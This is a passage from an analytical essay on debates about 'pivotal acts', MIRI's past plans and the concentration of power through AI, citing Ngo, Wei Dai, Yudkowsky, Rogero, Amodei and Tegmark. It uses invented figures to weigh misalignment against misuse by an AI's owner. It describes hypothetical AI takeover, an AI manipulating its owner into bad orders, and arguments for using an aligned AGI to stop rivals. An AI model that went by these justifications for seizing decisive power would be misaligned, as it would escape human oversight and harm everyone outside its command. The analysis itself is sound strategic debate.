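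The best evidence that MIRI gave this advice comes from Soares, who led the organisation for years. Taylor had reported that he often said "we" must create a human emulation, using nanotechnology that a "genie" AI had designed. Soares answered that this was his best concrete idea at the time, that he had no great confidence in it, and that by "we" he meant humanity, not MIRI. But he added that he regularly urged all AGI research teams to think "concretely and specifically about pivotal acts" and about how their technology could end the period of acute risk. Taylor replied that she had not meant to imply that the small group taking over the world had to be MIRI.

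Taylor is not a neutral witness, since she describes herself as a "dissident" at MIRI in 2017 who tried to gather a splinter group. Soares felt that she had misunderstood some of their conversations, though he believed she was truthfully reporting what she remembered. But the accusation that MIRI advised others doesn't depend on her memory, because Soares confirms the main part of it and *AGI Ruin* publicly argues for such an act. People can still dispute whether "take over the world" is a fair name for the act, since the phrase fits a surprise attack on the world's chips much better than it fits uploading a few volunteers.

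### Power-seeking whatever the motive

Ngo, who by then had worked at OpenAI for some years, argued in 2024 that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power. The term describes what people do, whatever their motives, so an unselfish group can fit it. His examples include raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, trying to control how AI's values are shaped, keeping research secret, and favoring people who worry about AI when awarding jobs and grants. He accepted that getting anything done requires some of this, but thought AI safety did more of it than most advocacy groups, partly because its members feel unusual urgency and responsibility.

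Ngo also claimed that the world has strong defences against people who seem to be gaining power, whatever reasons they give. Outsiders can't easily check a stated motive, and people who want power often invent good arguments for having it, so it is sensible for outsiders to look at who would end up with more power. He cited public criticism of billionaires who fund AI safety, of companies that keep their models private, and of researchers who won't say whose values an aligned AI would have. He thought the movement for open-source AI was partly a reaction of this kind.

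A pivotal act is a particularly clear example of the thinking Ngo warned about in a later addition. He thought people who believe their job is to "ensure" that things go well will try to control others, because others might be unreasonable enough to ruin the plan. When others resist, the planners become more worried and seek more control. He recommended contributing in ways that help if the rest of the world cooperates, and putting more effort into legitimacy.

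In the comments, Ngo applied the idea to MIRI. He said MIRI had tried to accumulate a lot of power while claiming that it would use the power the right way, for a pivotal act, and not the wrong way, to replace governments. Outsiders would have little reason to care about this difference. He thought MIRI had largely escaped their defences because the power it wanted was too strange for most people to notice, although some had reacted by calling it a cult.

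Habryka disagreed, arguing that MIRI was designing a blueprint for an institution that somebody else would run and whose power would apply only under certain conditions. Another commenter compared MIRI to a blacksmith who forges a sword for a customer who has said he will kill the king. The smith gets an ordinary price and no share of the kingdom, so it seems odd to call him power-seeking. The comparison defends the smith against the charge of seeking power, but the king would still have good reason to stop him from making the sword.

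A third commenter thought outsiders would distrust even a sovereign AI that its builders designed to serve everyone. MIRI's leaders might sincerely not care who launched it, as long as it had the goal they endorsed. But to people who did not already trust that goal, this would be about as reassuring as communists saying that anyone may build the AI if it follows Marxist doctrine. The commenter recognised that MIRI's goal was a good-faith attempt to include everybody, but did not expect every group to see it that way.

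MIRI acquired very little power of its own. According to Ngo, the foundation Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017, the same year it gave OpenAI $30 million. MIRI's greatest influence on who holds power over AI may have come through other people. According to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Shane Legg first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky had introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel.

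Wei Dai therefore includes DeepMind and OpenAI among the predictable results of MIRI's plan. Byrnes replied that giving talks and introducing people to investors were separate decisions from trying to build a Friendly AI. He doubted that DeepMind's founders were trying to beat MIRI, and guessed that they expected MIRI to fail at building anything powerful. Byrnes seems right about DeepMind, but MIRI still bears some responsibility for the race, because by spreading the idea that superintelligence would decide the future, it also gave ambitious people a reason to want superintelligence.

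Ngo's label fits the strategy better than it fits MIRI. A minimal aligned AGI would have given its operators overwhelming power, as Taylor reminded Habryka by quoting Arbital's warning about moral hazard. But MIRI itself gained hardly any power for the charge to explain.

### Whether the plan would have failed harmlessly

In 2026 Ngo began publishing a history of the previous decade of alignment research. He argues that the field meant to advance alignment faster than AI capabilities but mostly did the opposite, and that parts of it gained a lot of power along the way. He directs most of his criticism at Open Philanthropy and at researchers who worked at OpenAI, and praises the early circle around MIRI for its intellectual clarity. Wei Dai objected that the history left out MIRI's plan to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team and potentially only one philosopher. Wei Dai wrote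 that more money for MIRI in 2016 would have paid for an attempt at this.

Ngo asked for evidence that the plan still existed in 2016. Wei Dai cited the plan from about 2013, the lack of a clear retraction until much later, and a conversation some time after 2016 in which Taylor said that MIRI was recruiting people for a serious push towards AGI. Wei Dai also acknowledged that by 2016 MIRI was moving from a sovereign AI to a task AGI. Wei Dai's evidence is fairly weak, because organisations often drop plans without announcing it and the conversation with Taylor is a second-hand recollection.

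Ngo's main defence was that MIRI's plan "failed gracefully". MIRI intended to start by looking for a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner learns and makes decisions, work known as agent foundations, rather than by spending large amounts of money and computing power on systems it did not understand. If MIRI never found the theory, it would have no AGI to launch. If it did find one, it would understand its situation far better and could choose a new strategy. Ngo compared such a theory to expected utility theory, which changed how many people think about decisions.

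Events support part of this defence. About fourteen years before Wei Dai's post, Carl Shulman argued that one purpose of a small team was to have people who could abandon a design if they could not show it to be safe. In 2017 MIRI started a new programme that combined theory with a lot of software engineering, and in December 2020 Soares announced that it had largely failed. In a reply under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a staff member describes a research push in 2020 and 2021 as "absolutely the right bet", even though it led to essentially nothing. None of this work produced an AGI, and MIRI's leaders said openly that it had not succeeded.

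But a theory can also fail because of an error that nobody notices. Wei Dai gave the example of cryptography, where researchers have published security proofs for the whole field to examine and found years later that a proof rested on a false assumption. A small team working fast and in secret would have far fewer people to catch its mistakes. Wei Dai thinks it was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas for a safe AI were far from right, because if they had been almost right, MIRI itself would have had a high chance of destroying the world.

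Ngo acknowledges that he has a stake in the question because he now works on agent foundations. His defence is still a good answer to the claim that MIRI was as reckless as a company that trains ever larger models. It does not help much against the accusation about power, because a plan that concentrates power does so when it succeeds. Better theory might have led MIRI to choose a different plan, but would not by itself have given anyone outside MIRI a say in the choice.

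### The confidential years

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would by default keep most of its new results private. It feared that progress on alignment might also help people build dangerous AI, and it wanted its researchers to think without censoring themselves. These are sensible reasons, but the policy covered the period in which MIRI was most likely to have been working towards a minimal aligned AGI. Habryka's knowledge of MIRI is the best argument that it had no takeover plan, but he says he understands those four or five years much less well. He thinks the confidential research was "possibly in an attempt to maybe just build an aligned AI system".

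Some of the silence also had personal causes. Taylor writes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that she had said little in public about her time there, largely because she was afraid. Others may know things that they feel bound not to repeat. Wei Dai, a critic outside MIRI, seems to know which act Yudkowsky favoured, though most of the people arguing about it do not. When he criticised the idea of destroying the world's GPUs, he noted that Yudkowsky really had a different task in mind. He thought that task had similar problems, but he was not sure whether he could discuss it because he did not remember why Yudkowsky kept it secret.

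Even a full description of the act might not reveal who would have given the orders. One commenter strongly suspected that if MIRI had been first to obtain a powerful AI, it would have used it or given it to successors it had chosen. Yudkowsky considered the American government incompetent and the AI companies reckless, so it was hard to see whom else he would trust. Habryka answered that this did not fit his many conversations with MIRI employees, or Yudkowsky's insistence that the AI have a goal all sides could see was neutral, and he offered to bet on what MIRI's staff would say. Their private answers, or an internal plan from 2017 to 2020 that named the people in command, would be better evidence than anything in the public record. Such a plan may not exist, because the research failed before MIRI had an AGI to command.

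## Whether pessimists treat concentrated power as a tool or a risk

The public record doesn't settle who would have commanded MIRI's AI. A broader charge concerns anyone who expects AI built by present methods to be fatal, and how such people weigh one danger against another. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Pessimists recommend a pivotal act, which requires overwhelming power.
2. They rank the concentration of power low among the dangers of AI.
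3. So they see overwhelming power as a tool and not as a danger.

Yudkowsky recommended such an act in 2022, but many pessimists don't. MIRI now asks for an international ban. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that companies will probably build AGI before anyone can control it, and he opposes the race altogether. A pessimist might also hope for strong intelligence enhancement, which counts as pivotal but doesn't give anyone military power. The charge therefore applies at most to pessimists who want somebody to use an aligned AGI to stop everyone else.

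### The ruler who dies with everyone else

Pessimists often rank concentrated power low as a risk, and Joe Rogero explains why in a dialogue based on conversations he has had at least twice. The characters are Norm and Joe. Norm fears that a few people will build a superintelligence and rule the world forever. Joe thinks this is possible but unlikely, because the would-be ruler will most likely die along with everyone else.

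Norm imagines that Elon Musk owns an AI that does whatever he wants. If Musk orders it to make Mars habitable and it takes him literally, it may use up the Earth for materials. If it aims at what he meant, it has to guess whether he would give up the redwoods to reach Mars a few months sooner, and how he would want it to treat people who tried to stop it. Musk's own answers would depend on how the AI asked the question. He might also give an order while drunk and later regret it. An AI that simply obeyed would destroy things he valued, and it could make its own work easier by steering him towards orders that were bad for him. Joe expects most such attempts to end with everyone dead and an AI at work in an empty world.

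To avoid this, the AI would have to care about what Musk would want on reflection and about the kind of person he was becoming. That amounts to coherent extrapolated volition for one man, and Joe thinks almost achieving it isn't safe. When Norm asks what would happen if somebody did achieve it, Joe admits that concentrated power would then be a real problem. Some owners would insist on including everybody, and an average person's wishes might at least lead to something better than extinction, but a "moral monster" would ruin the future. Joe worries about this too, but he thinks very few of the paths now open lead there.

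The dialogue gives good reasons not to trust an AI with an open-ended wish, but weaker reasons to think that an AI's owner can't become a tyrant. Tyrants need soldiers, informers and police, not someone to fulfil their deepest wishes, and an AI could do that work as a series of limited jobs. A task AGI that could find and destroy the world's GPUs without killing anybody could presumably also find and arrest its owner's opponents. So a pessimist who counts on a task AGI to carry out a pivotal act can't dismiss tyranny on the grounds that no AI will do what its owner means. Rogero doesn't make this mistake, since the dialogue doesn't recommend a pivotal act.

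A commenter under the dialogue objected that a lasting dictatorship needs weaker AI than human extinction does. Mass surveillance and automatic weapons might be enough, so dictatorship could come first. Rogero grants part of this. Joe calls current AI a serious risk for surveillance and censorship, and is confident only about rulers who own a superintelligence. A pivotal act needs AI of roughly that strength, so Joe's narrower claim is the relevant one.

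### How a small danger can decide the choice

Suppose a project is considering a pivotal act. Let *a* be the chance that its AI obeys, and *c* the chance that the owner then misuses the power. Assume that everyone dies if the AI disobeys. Let *s* be the chance of a good outcome if the project gives up the act and people try something else, such as a ban. The figures below are invented for illustration.

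If *a* is 5% and *c* is 40%, there is a 95% chance that the AI kills everyone, a 2% chance (5% × 40%) that the owner abuses the power, and a 3% chance that things go well. A pessimist who compares 95% with 2% is right to call misalignment the far greater danger.

The plan can succeed only in the 5% of futures in which the AI obeys, and misuse spoils 40% of those. If *a* is the chance that the AI obeys and *c* is the chance of misuse when it does, the chance of success is *a*(1 − *c*), or 3%. Misuse would reduce the chance of success by the same proportion if *a* were 50% or 0.5%.

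Now suppose that *s* is 4%. A planner who ignores misuse compares 5% with 4% and goes ahead, while one who counts it compares 3% with 4% and does not. Misalignment is almost fifty times as likely as abuse, but a danger that makes up a small share of the total risk can still determine whether a plan is a good one.

The result also depends on how bad the owner's rule would be. Let *v* be the value of living under an owner who misuses the power, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a good future is worth 1. The plan is then worth *a*(1 − *c* + *cv*).

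| What the planner assumes | Value of the act | Value of the other route |
|---|---|---|
| The owner never misuses the power | 5% | 4% |
| The owner's rule is as bad as extinction (*v* = 0) | 3% | 4% |
| The owner's rule is worth half a good future (*v* = ½) | 4% | 4% |
| The same, but a race lowers *a* to 4% | 3.2% | 4% |
| The owner's rule is much worse than extinction (*v* = −1) | 1% | 4% |

The two choices are equally good if the owner's rule is worth half as much as a good future. But if rivals learn of the plan and everyone hurries, projects have less time for alignment, and even a drop in *a* from 5% to 4% makes the act the worse choice again.

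A fair comparison between a pivotal act and a ban has to count the risk of abuse against both, because a ban also gives somebody power. If a ban had a 5% chance of preventing extinction and its enforcers had a 20% chance of ruining the result, *s* would be 4%.

If the owner's rule is worth no more than extinction, misuse reverses the decision whenever *c* is greater than 1 − *s*/*a*. With *s* at 4% and *a* at 5%, any chance of misuse above 20% reverses it. If *s* were only 1%, the chance of misuse would have to be above 80%. So a pessimist can disregard misuse when deciding whether to act only if every other route is much less likely to work than the AI is to obey. Pessimism about alignment doesn't establish that, because it also implies that *a* is small.

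Misuse still affects the choice of act for someone who thinks no other route has any chance. A second project might let outsiders inspect its AI and veto its orders, though this would slow the project down. If supervision lowered *a* to 4% and *c* to 10%, the project's chance of success would be 3.6%, against 3% for the unsupervised project. A consistent pessimist would choose the supervised project even though its AI is slightly more likely to kill everyone.

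### A billion deaths as an acceptable risk

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That is a startling risk to accept on behalf of people nobody has asked, but it is easy to defend given his other beliefs. A 50% chance of a billion deaths means half a billion expected deaths, whereas a 95% chance of losing all eight billion people means 7.6 billion.

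Yudkowsky was replying to people who thought he demanded perfect or provable alignment. He wanted to show how little he was asking for, and he believed present methods could not achieve even that. He added, "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment". The remark sets a minimum standard for a technical problem, so it is poor evidence that he would be content with a plan that killed a billion people.

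But the standard doesn't cover who rules the survivors. An AI that left seven billion people alive as one man's property would meet it. That may be acceptable in a definition of alignment, which concerns whether the AI does what its builders intend, but it leaves out part of what makes a plan good. When Yudkowsky argues for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin*, he discusses whether the AI would be safe and whether it would be strong enough, but not what its operators might do with it next.

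He also says that anyone who can build an AI that isn't roughly certain to kill everybody could probably get the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort. If he is right, a single figure of 5% for *a* is misleading. Probably nobody will ever have an AI worth using, but a project that does have one might be 95% sure that it will obey. If *c* is still 40%, that project faces a 5% chance of misalignment and a 38% chance of abuse.

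So the pessimist's ranking may be correct for someone choosing a research topic today but badly wrong for someone about to switch the system on. Waiting until then to settle who should be in command would be risky, because the project might have a lead of only a few months and the people already in charge would have the most to gain from changing nothing.

### Which pessimists count the owner's conduct

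Yudkowsky treats concentrated power as a risk in some places. He proposed CEV partly so that an AI's builders would have no larger say than anyone else. He posted *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which includes a standard of trustworthy command, on 30 May 2022, days before *AGI Ruin*. He plainly knows that it matters who is in charge, but his argument for the pivotal act includes neither safeguard, and many readers will know that argument without having read the rest.

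Bensinger argues against a taboo on pivotal acts without considering how an act's owner would behave. He mentions "additional moral hazards" when describing what Critch might say against such acts, but gives them no weight when he considers futures in which humanity needs one. If an act is necessary and its owner then becomes a tyrant, humanity survives but doesn't get most of what Bensinger hopes for.

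Rogero says that a sane civilisation would both solve alignment and align its AI to everyone, but that solving alignment is far more pressing. He expects people to deal with the question of whose values an AI should serve if they manage to slow the race down. That order is reasonable for someone who wants a ban, because a ban would allow time for both, but a project that intends to act within months of building an AGI can't put the question off.

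Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, count concentrated power among the problems to solve during a ban. A commenter on the 80,000 Hours profile *Extreme power concentration* goes further and calls a ban on superintelligence, at least until people know how to make it safe, a favourite remedy for concentrated power as well. The commenter complains that the profile doesn't list it. People who want nobody to own a superintelligence are hardly treating it as a tool, even if they rank abuse low among the dangers.

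### Extinction compared with tyranny

A pessimist might accept a high chance of abuse because extinction seems so much worse. Joe says in Rogero's dialogue that rule by a narcissistic and cruel owner would be awful, though perhaps not as bad as everyone dying. This is a judgement about *v*, which is different from failing to notice the danger.

Some people put *v* close to 1. Another commenter on the 80,000 Hours profile thinks that a single ruler would need very little altruism to give everyone on Earth an excellent life, because AI would make the means so cheap, and that the main loss would be an end to moral progress. A LessWrong writer is guardedly optimistic, arguing that people tend to become better under good circumstances and that nearly perfect power and knowledge are the best circumstances. If *v* is 0.9, the act in the example is worth 4.8%, and the possibility of abuse hardly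 changes the decision.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile for 80,000 Hours in 2025, considers the prospect of abundance plausible but not especially compelling, since the rulers would have to choose to share it. She gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. An AI-run regime might also be much harder to remove. Strikes would achieve nothing once machines did all the work, and the ruler's death might change little if the AIs kept enforcing the ruler's values. Even a fairly decent ruler could make a moral mistake permanent, as the Romans or Victorians might have done if they had fixed their policies for all time.

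A tyranny that can't end shares with extinction the feature pessimists find most alarming, which is that nobody gets to try again. These objections don't show that tyranny is as bad as extinction, since people under a tyrant are still alive, and some would prefer that to any gamble with everyone's life. But *v* might be negative if the ruler is cruel, so a planner who leaves it at 0.9 is relying on an optimistic view of human beings.

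### Trust in one's own side

Another explanation is that people fear concentrated power mainly when others would hold it. Tegmark describes a camp within AI safety whose members argue that superintelligence is inevitable, so it is better if their own group builds it. Suppose a planner puts *c* at 40% for strangers and 5% for friends. With *a* at 5%, the act looks worth 3% if strangers carry it out and 4.75% if friends do. If the alternative is worth 4%, the planner concludes that only the friends should act. Staff at every company could reason this way about the other companies, and the companies would end up racing.

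The economist Robin Hanson has made the related accusation that people who discuss AI risk seek too much control over the values that will steer the future. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), finds parts of Hanson's critique implausible but thinks it identifies a real discomfort. Pessimists argue that small differences in an AI's goals could ruin the future. Someone who believes this has some reason to worry about differences between people's goals too, including between their own goals and those of the friends they would put in charge.

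This explanation fits MIRI in its early years, when it intended to build Friendly AI itself. It fits Yudkowsky's account of CEV less well, because he wanted a rule that he and al-Qaeda could both accept. It does not fit MIRI's present proposal, which would ban all companies, including careful ones, from building superintelligence.

A useful test is to ask supporters whether they would still want a pivotal act if only a laboratory they distrusted could perform it. Supporters who say yes must believe that every alternative is hopeless, while those who say no regard concentrated power as dangerous but are relying on their own judgment of who can be trusted with it.

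### A gamble or a key

Jan Kulveit suggested in 2022 that expecting doom makes people favour plans that increase variance, the spread of possible results, because someone who will probably lose anyway has little to lose from a wild attempt. People who are "a few bits more optimistic" may be much less keen on such plans, especially when nobody knows what the spread looks like.

A bit here is a doubling of the odds. Someone who gives humanity a 2% chance puts the odds at 2 to 98. Someone three bits more optimistic puts them at 16 to 98, or a chance of about 14%. A drastic plan with a 5% chance of success is attractive to the first person and reckless to the second, although both think humanity will probably fail.

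Bensinger accepted the general point about variance but thought it the wrong way to understand pivotal acts. In his view, a good future is a very specific target, and a pivotal act is a specific means of reaching it. He wrote that supporters don't want to gamble again in the hope of a better result. He and Kulveit disagree about whether any such acts are necessary, or sufficient, for a good future.

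The comparison is a good answer to the idea that pessimists will welcome any drastic act, because most drastic acts would do no good, just as most keys don't fit a given lock. If Bensinger sees it this way, he should be more selective than an ordinary gambler, and he has no reason to support an act merely because it is bold.

But trying a key is still a gamble for someone who doesn't know whether it fits, and the attempt might itself kill everyone or install a dictator. The comparison also gives a reason to consider the owner's conduct. If a good future requires many things to go right together, the behaviour of the people who hold the power is presumably one of them, so a plan that specifies the nanotechnology in detail but not the command structure is incomplete.

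Kulveit's and Bensinger's explanations may each be true of different people. Someone who believes that only one kind of act can work will put *s* near zero, so the risk of misuse will rarely change their decision to attempt it. Someone who expects to lose may stop thinking carefully about *c*, because a plan with unknown risks feels no worse than certain death. Critics can challenge Bensinger's position by arguing about the alternatives. The second attitude is closer to what the critics have in mind, but no one in this exchange defends it.

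### Seeking a lead because of the fear of tyranny

People who are less worried about misalignment sometimes want concentrated power too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep rivals from getting the equipment they need. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported its efforts to spread democracy. More and more countries would join until the remaining rivals were better off if they stopped competing. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies permanently have the upper hand.

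Amodei wants this lead because he fears what others would do with it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that the use of AI to seize power probably deserves substantially more worry than its use by individuals and small groups for destruction. He lists the possible culprits in order of severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including by implication his own.

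Amodei also compares a democracy's AI weapons to an immune system that might turn on the body. He would ban governments from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home, and he worries that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He therefore treats the same power as both a tool and a danger.

Amodei has kept arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Anthropic's statement after the 2025 Paris AI summit stressed that they need to keep the lead. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He again proposes that democracies share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members of this coalition would keep authority over their own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression, and ideally the whole world would eventually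 join. He also says that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with AI alone, so each needs checks on its power.

Unlike a pivotal act, the entente would involve many governments, most of them answerable to voters, and would grow by persuasion as well as pressure. But it relies on a similar advantage, because countries outside it would have to accept terms set by a coalition they could not defeat. Amodei also argues that a balance of power would not be enough, because rival blocs might deter one another while each used AI to repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI of their own. This is a good objection to the idea that rivals always keep power in check.

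Current Affairs, a magazine of politics and culture, criticizes the plan and calls Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic" because it divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. In terms of the example, the magazine thinks he has set *c* too low for his own side. Amodei concedes that safeguards are eroding in some democracies, but his strategy depends on the coalition's members behaving much better than their rivals.

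In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark argues that if the West races, China will race too, and both will neglect safety. He calls this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because both sides lose if either one finishes. He expects it to lead to an eternal *Nineteen Eighty-Four* under a machine instead of an eternal 1991. A commenter on the essay thought Tegmark and Amodei mainly disagreed about whether loss of control or permanent authoritarianism is the greater danger. The commenter noted that Amodei puts the chance of doom at 5–25%, and guessed that he puts the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody intervenes.

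A calculation with more invented numbers shows why the two men can disagree so sharply. Suppose an autocracy and a coalition of democracies are equally likely to build a decisive AI first. If the AI obeys, the autocracy has a 90% chance of misusing it and the coalition a 20% chance. If *a* is the chance that the AI obeys, the overall chance of a good future is *a* × (½ × 10% + ½ × 80%), or 0.45*a*. If the coalition could guarantee that it won, the chance would be 0.8*a*. Racing would have to cut *a* by more than about 44% before the entente did more harm than good, whether *a* started at 85% or at 5%.

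So pessimism about alignment isn't enough to reject the entente if somebody is certain to build the AI anyway, but it becomes decisive once there is a third option. Suppose that an agreement not to build AGI yet has a 10% chance of ending well. Even with no loss from racing, the entente offers a pessimist whose *a* is 5% a 4% chance, so the agreement is better. It offers someone whose *a* is 85% a 68% chance, so the entente is better. Amodei is sceptical about most kinds of international cooperation on AI, which makes the agreement look even worse to him.

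Tegmark's third option is to develop only "tool AI", which people can control and use for particular purposes. Countries would set safety standards for AI as they do for drugs and aircraft, and AGI would have to wait until its makers could give numerical guarantees. He compares this with jet engines, whose failure rate is below 0.0001% per hour. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, and then to join in "strong-arming the rest of the world" into doing the same. Even a pessimist who rejects the race therefore relies on two great powers to coerce everyone else, though with far less power than an AGI would give them.

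Another critic, on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that an American lead would last. Unless there is a clear gap between highly capable AI and superintelligence, rivals may catch up, and the leader would then need military threats to enforce its safety rules. If so, the entente might create the dangers of concentrated power without the stability that is supposed to justify them.

### A monopoly to stop dangerous technology

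In the 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar accepts that concentrated power could reduce other dangers. A single AI developer would have no competitors to tempt it into neglecting safety, and fewer people would have access to AI that could design biological weapons. A single dominant country would also remove the risk of war between great powers. But Hadshar replies that there are other ways to manage these dangers, such as regulation and better alignment methods, and that the struggle to reach a monopoly could make people take more risks. She adds that some measures help with both problems. For example, an audit that finds hidden goals in an AI makes a takeover harder for both people and machines.

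The commenter who expects a ruler to be able to provide excellent lives cheaply finds these replies inadequate. On this view, some monopoly is necessary even if every AI obeys its owner, because obedient superintelligences could design cheap weapons for anyone who asked. The main example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. Existing living things might be unable to digest or resist them, so they could spread without limit. The commenter considers three ways to live with such weapons and rejects each as insufficient by itself:

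- **Defence.** People would need protection against every weapon that a superintelligence could cheaply design, and an answer to mirror life might not stop drones the size of insects.
- **Deterrence.** Nuclear deterrence works among a small number of governments, but among millions of owners somebody would eventually be willing to attack.
- **Control of materials.** Nuclear weapons need rare materials and cost billions, whereas stopping mirror life might mean inspecting every laboratory on Earth. Enforcers with that much reach might as well restrict superintelligence directly.

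The commenter concludes that governments must restrict the most powerful AIs and be strong enough to enforce this against people who resist. Either their surveillance keeps expanding as AI becomes cheaper to train, or the first owners of superintelligence carry out an early pivotal act. Even if good defences exist, somebody would need a monopoly while people installed them, because nobody can recall a powerful AI model once it has spread.

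This case for a pivotal act doesn't require pessimism about alignment. It depends on AIs being obedient, since the more obedient they are, the more useful they are to terrorists. The commenter's fear of human misuse is also a counterexample to the suggestion that people support pivotal acts only because they underrate that risk.

The argument is weakest on permanence. The commenter is cautious about spreading AI because nobody could undo it, but a monopoly over superintelligence might be just as hard to undo. The commenter also demands near-perfect protection from defences while accepting considerable risk from the monopolist. If defences must work against every possible weapon, the world also needs protection from anyone who might rule, including those who inherit the system later.

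Another participant tentatively agreed that some concentration of power, possibly a lot, is probably necessary. If no group's AI was far ahead of the rest, people might still be able to build protected areas with AI-assisted defences. This would fail if one group had a large lead, so it is most likely to work in a world where nobody could carry out a pivotal act anyway.

To guard against abuse, the commenter would keep the number of superintelligences small and widen political control over them. The American Congress might vote on an AI's priorities, or the AI might consult digital stand-ins for the voters. Developers could also train it from the start to follow fixed rules that its operators can't change. These safeguards are better than a promise from the owner, and *AGI Ruin* lacks them. But the commenter expects the United States and China to keep every other country from developing an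 AI with loyalties of its own, so a vote in Congress would protect Americans but give Brazilians and Nigerians no vote.
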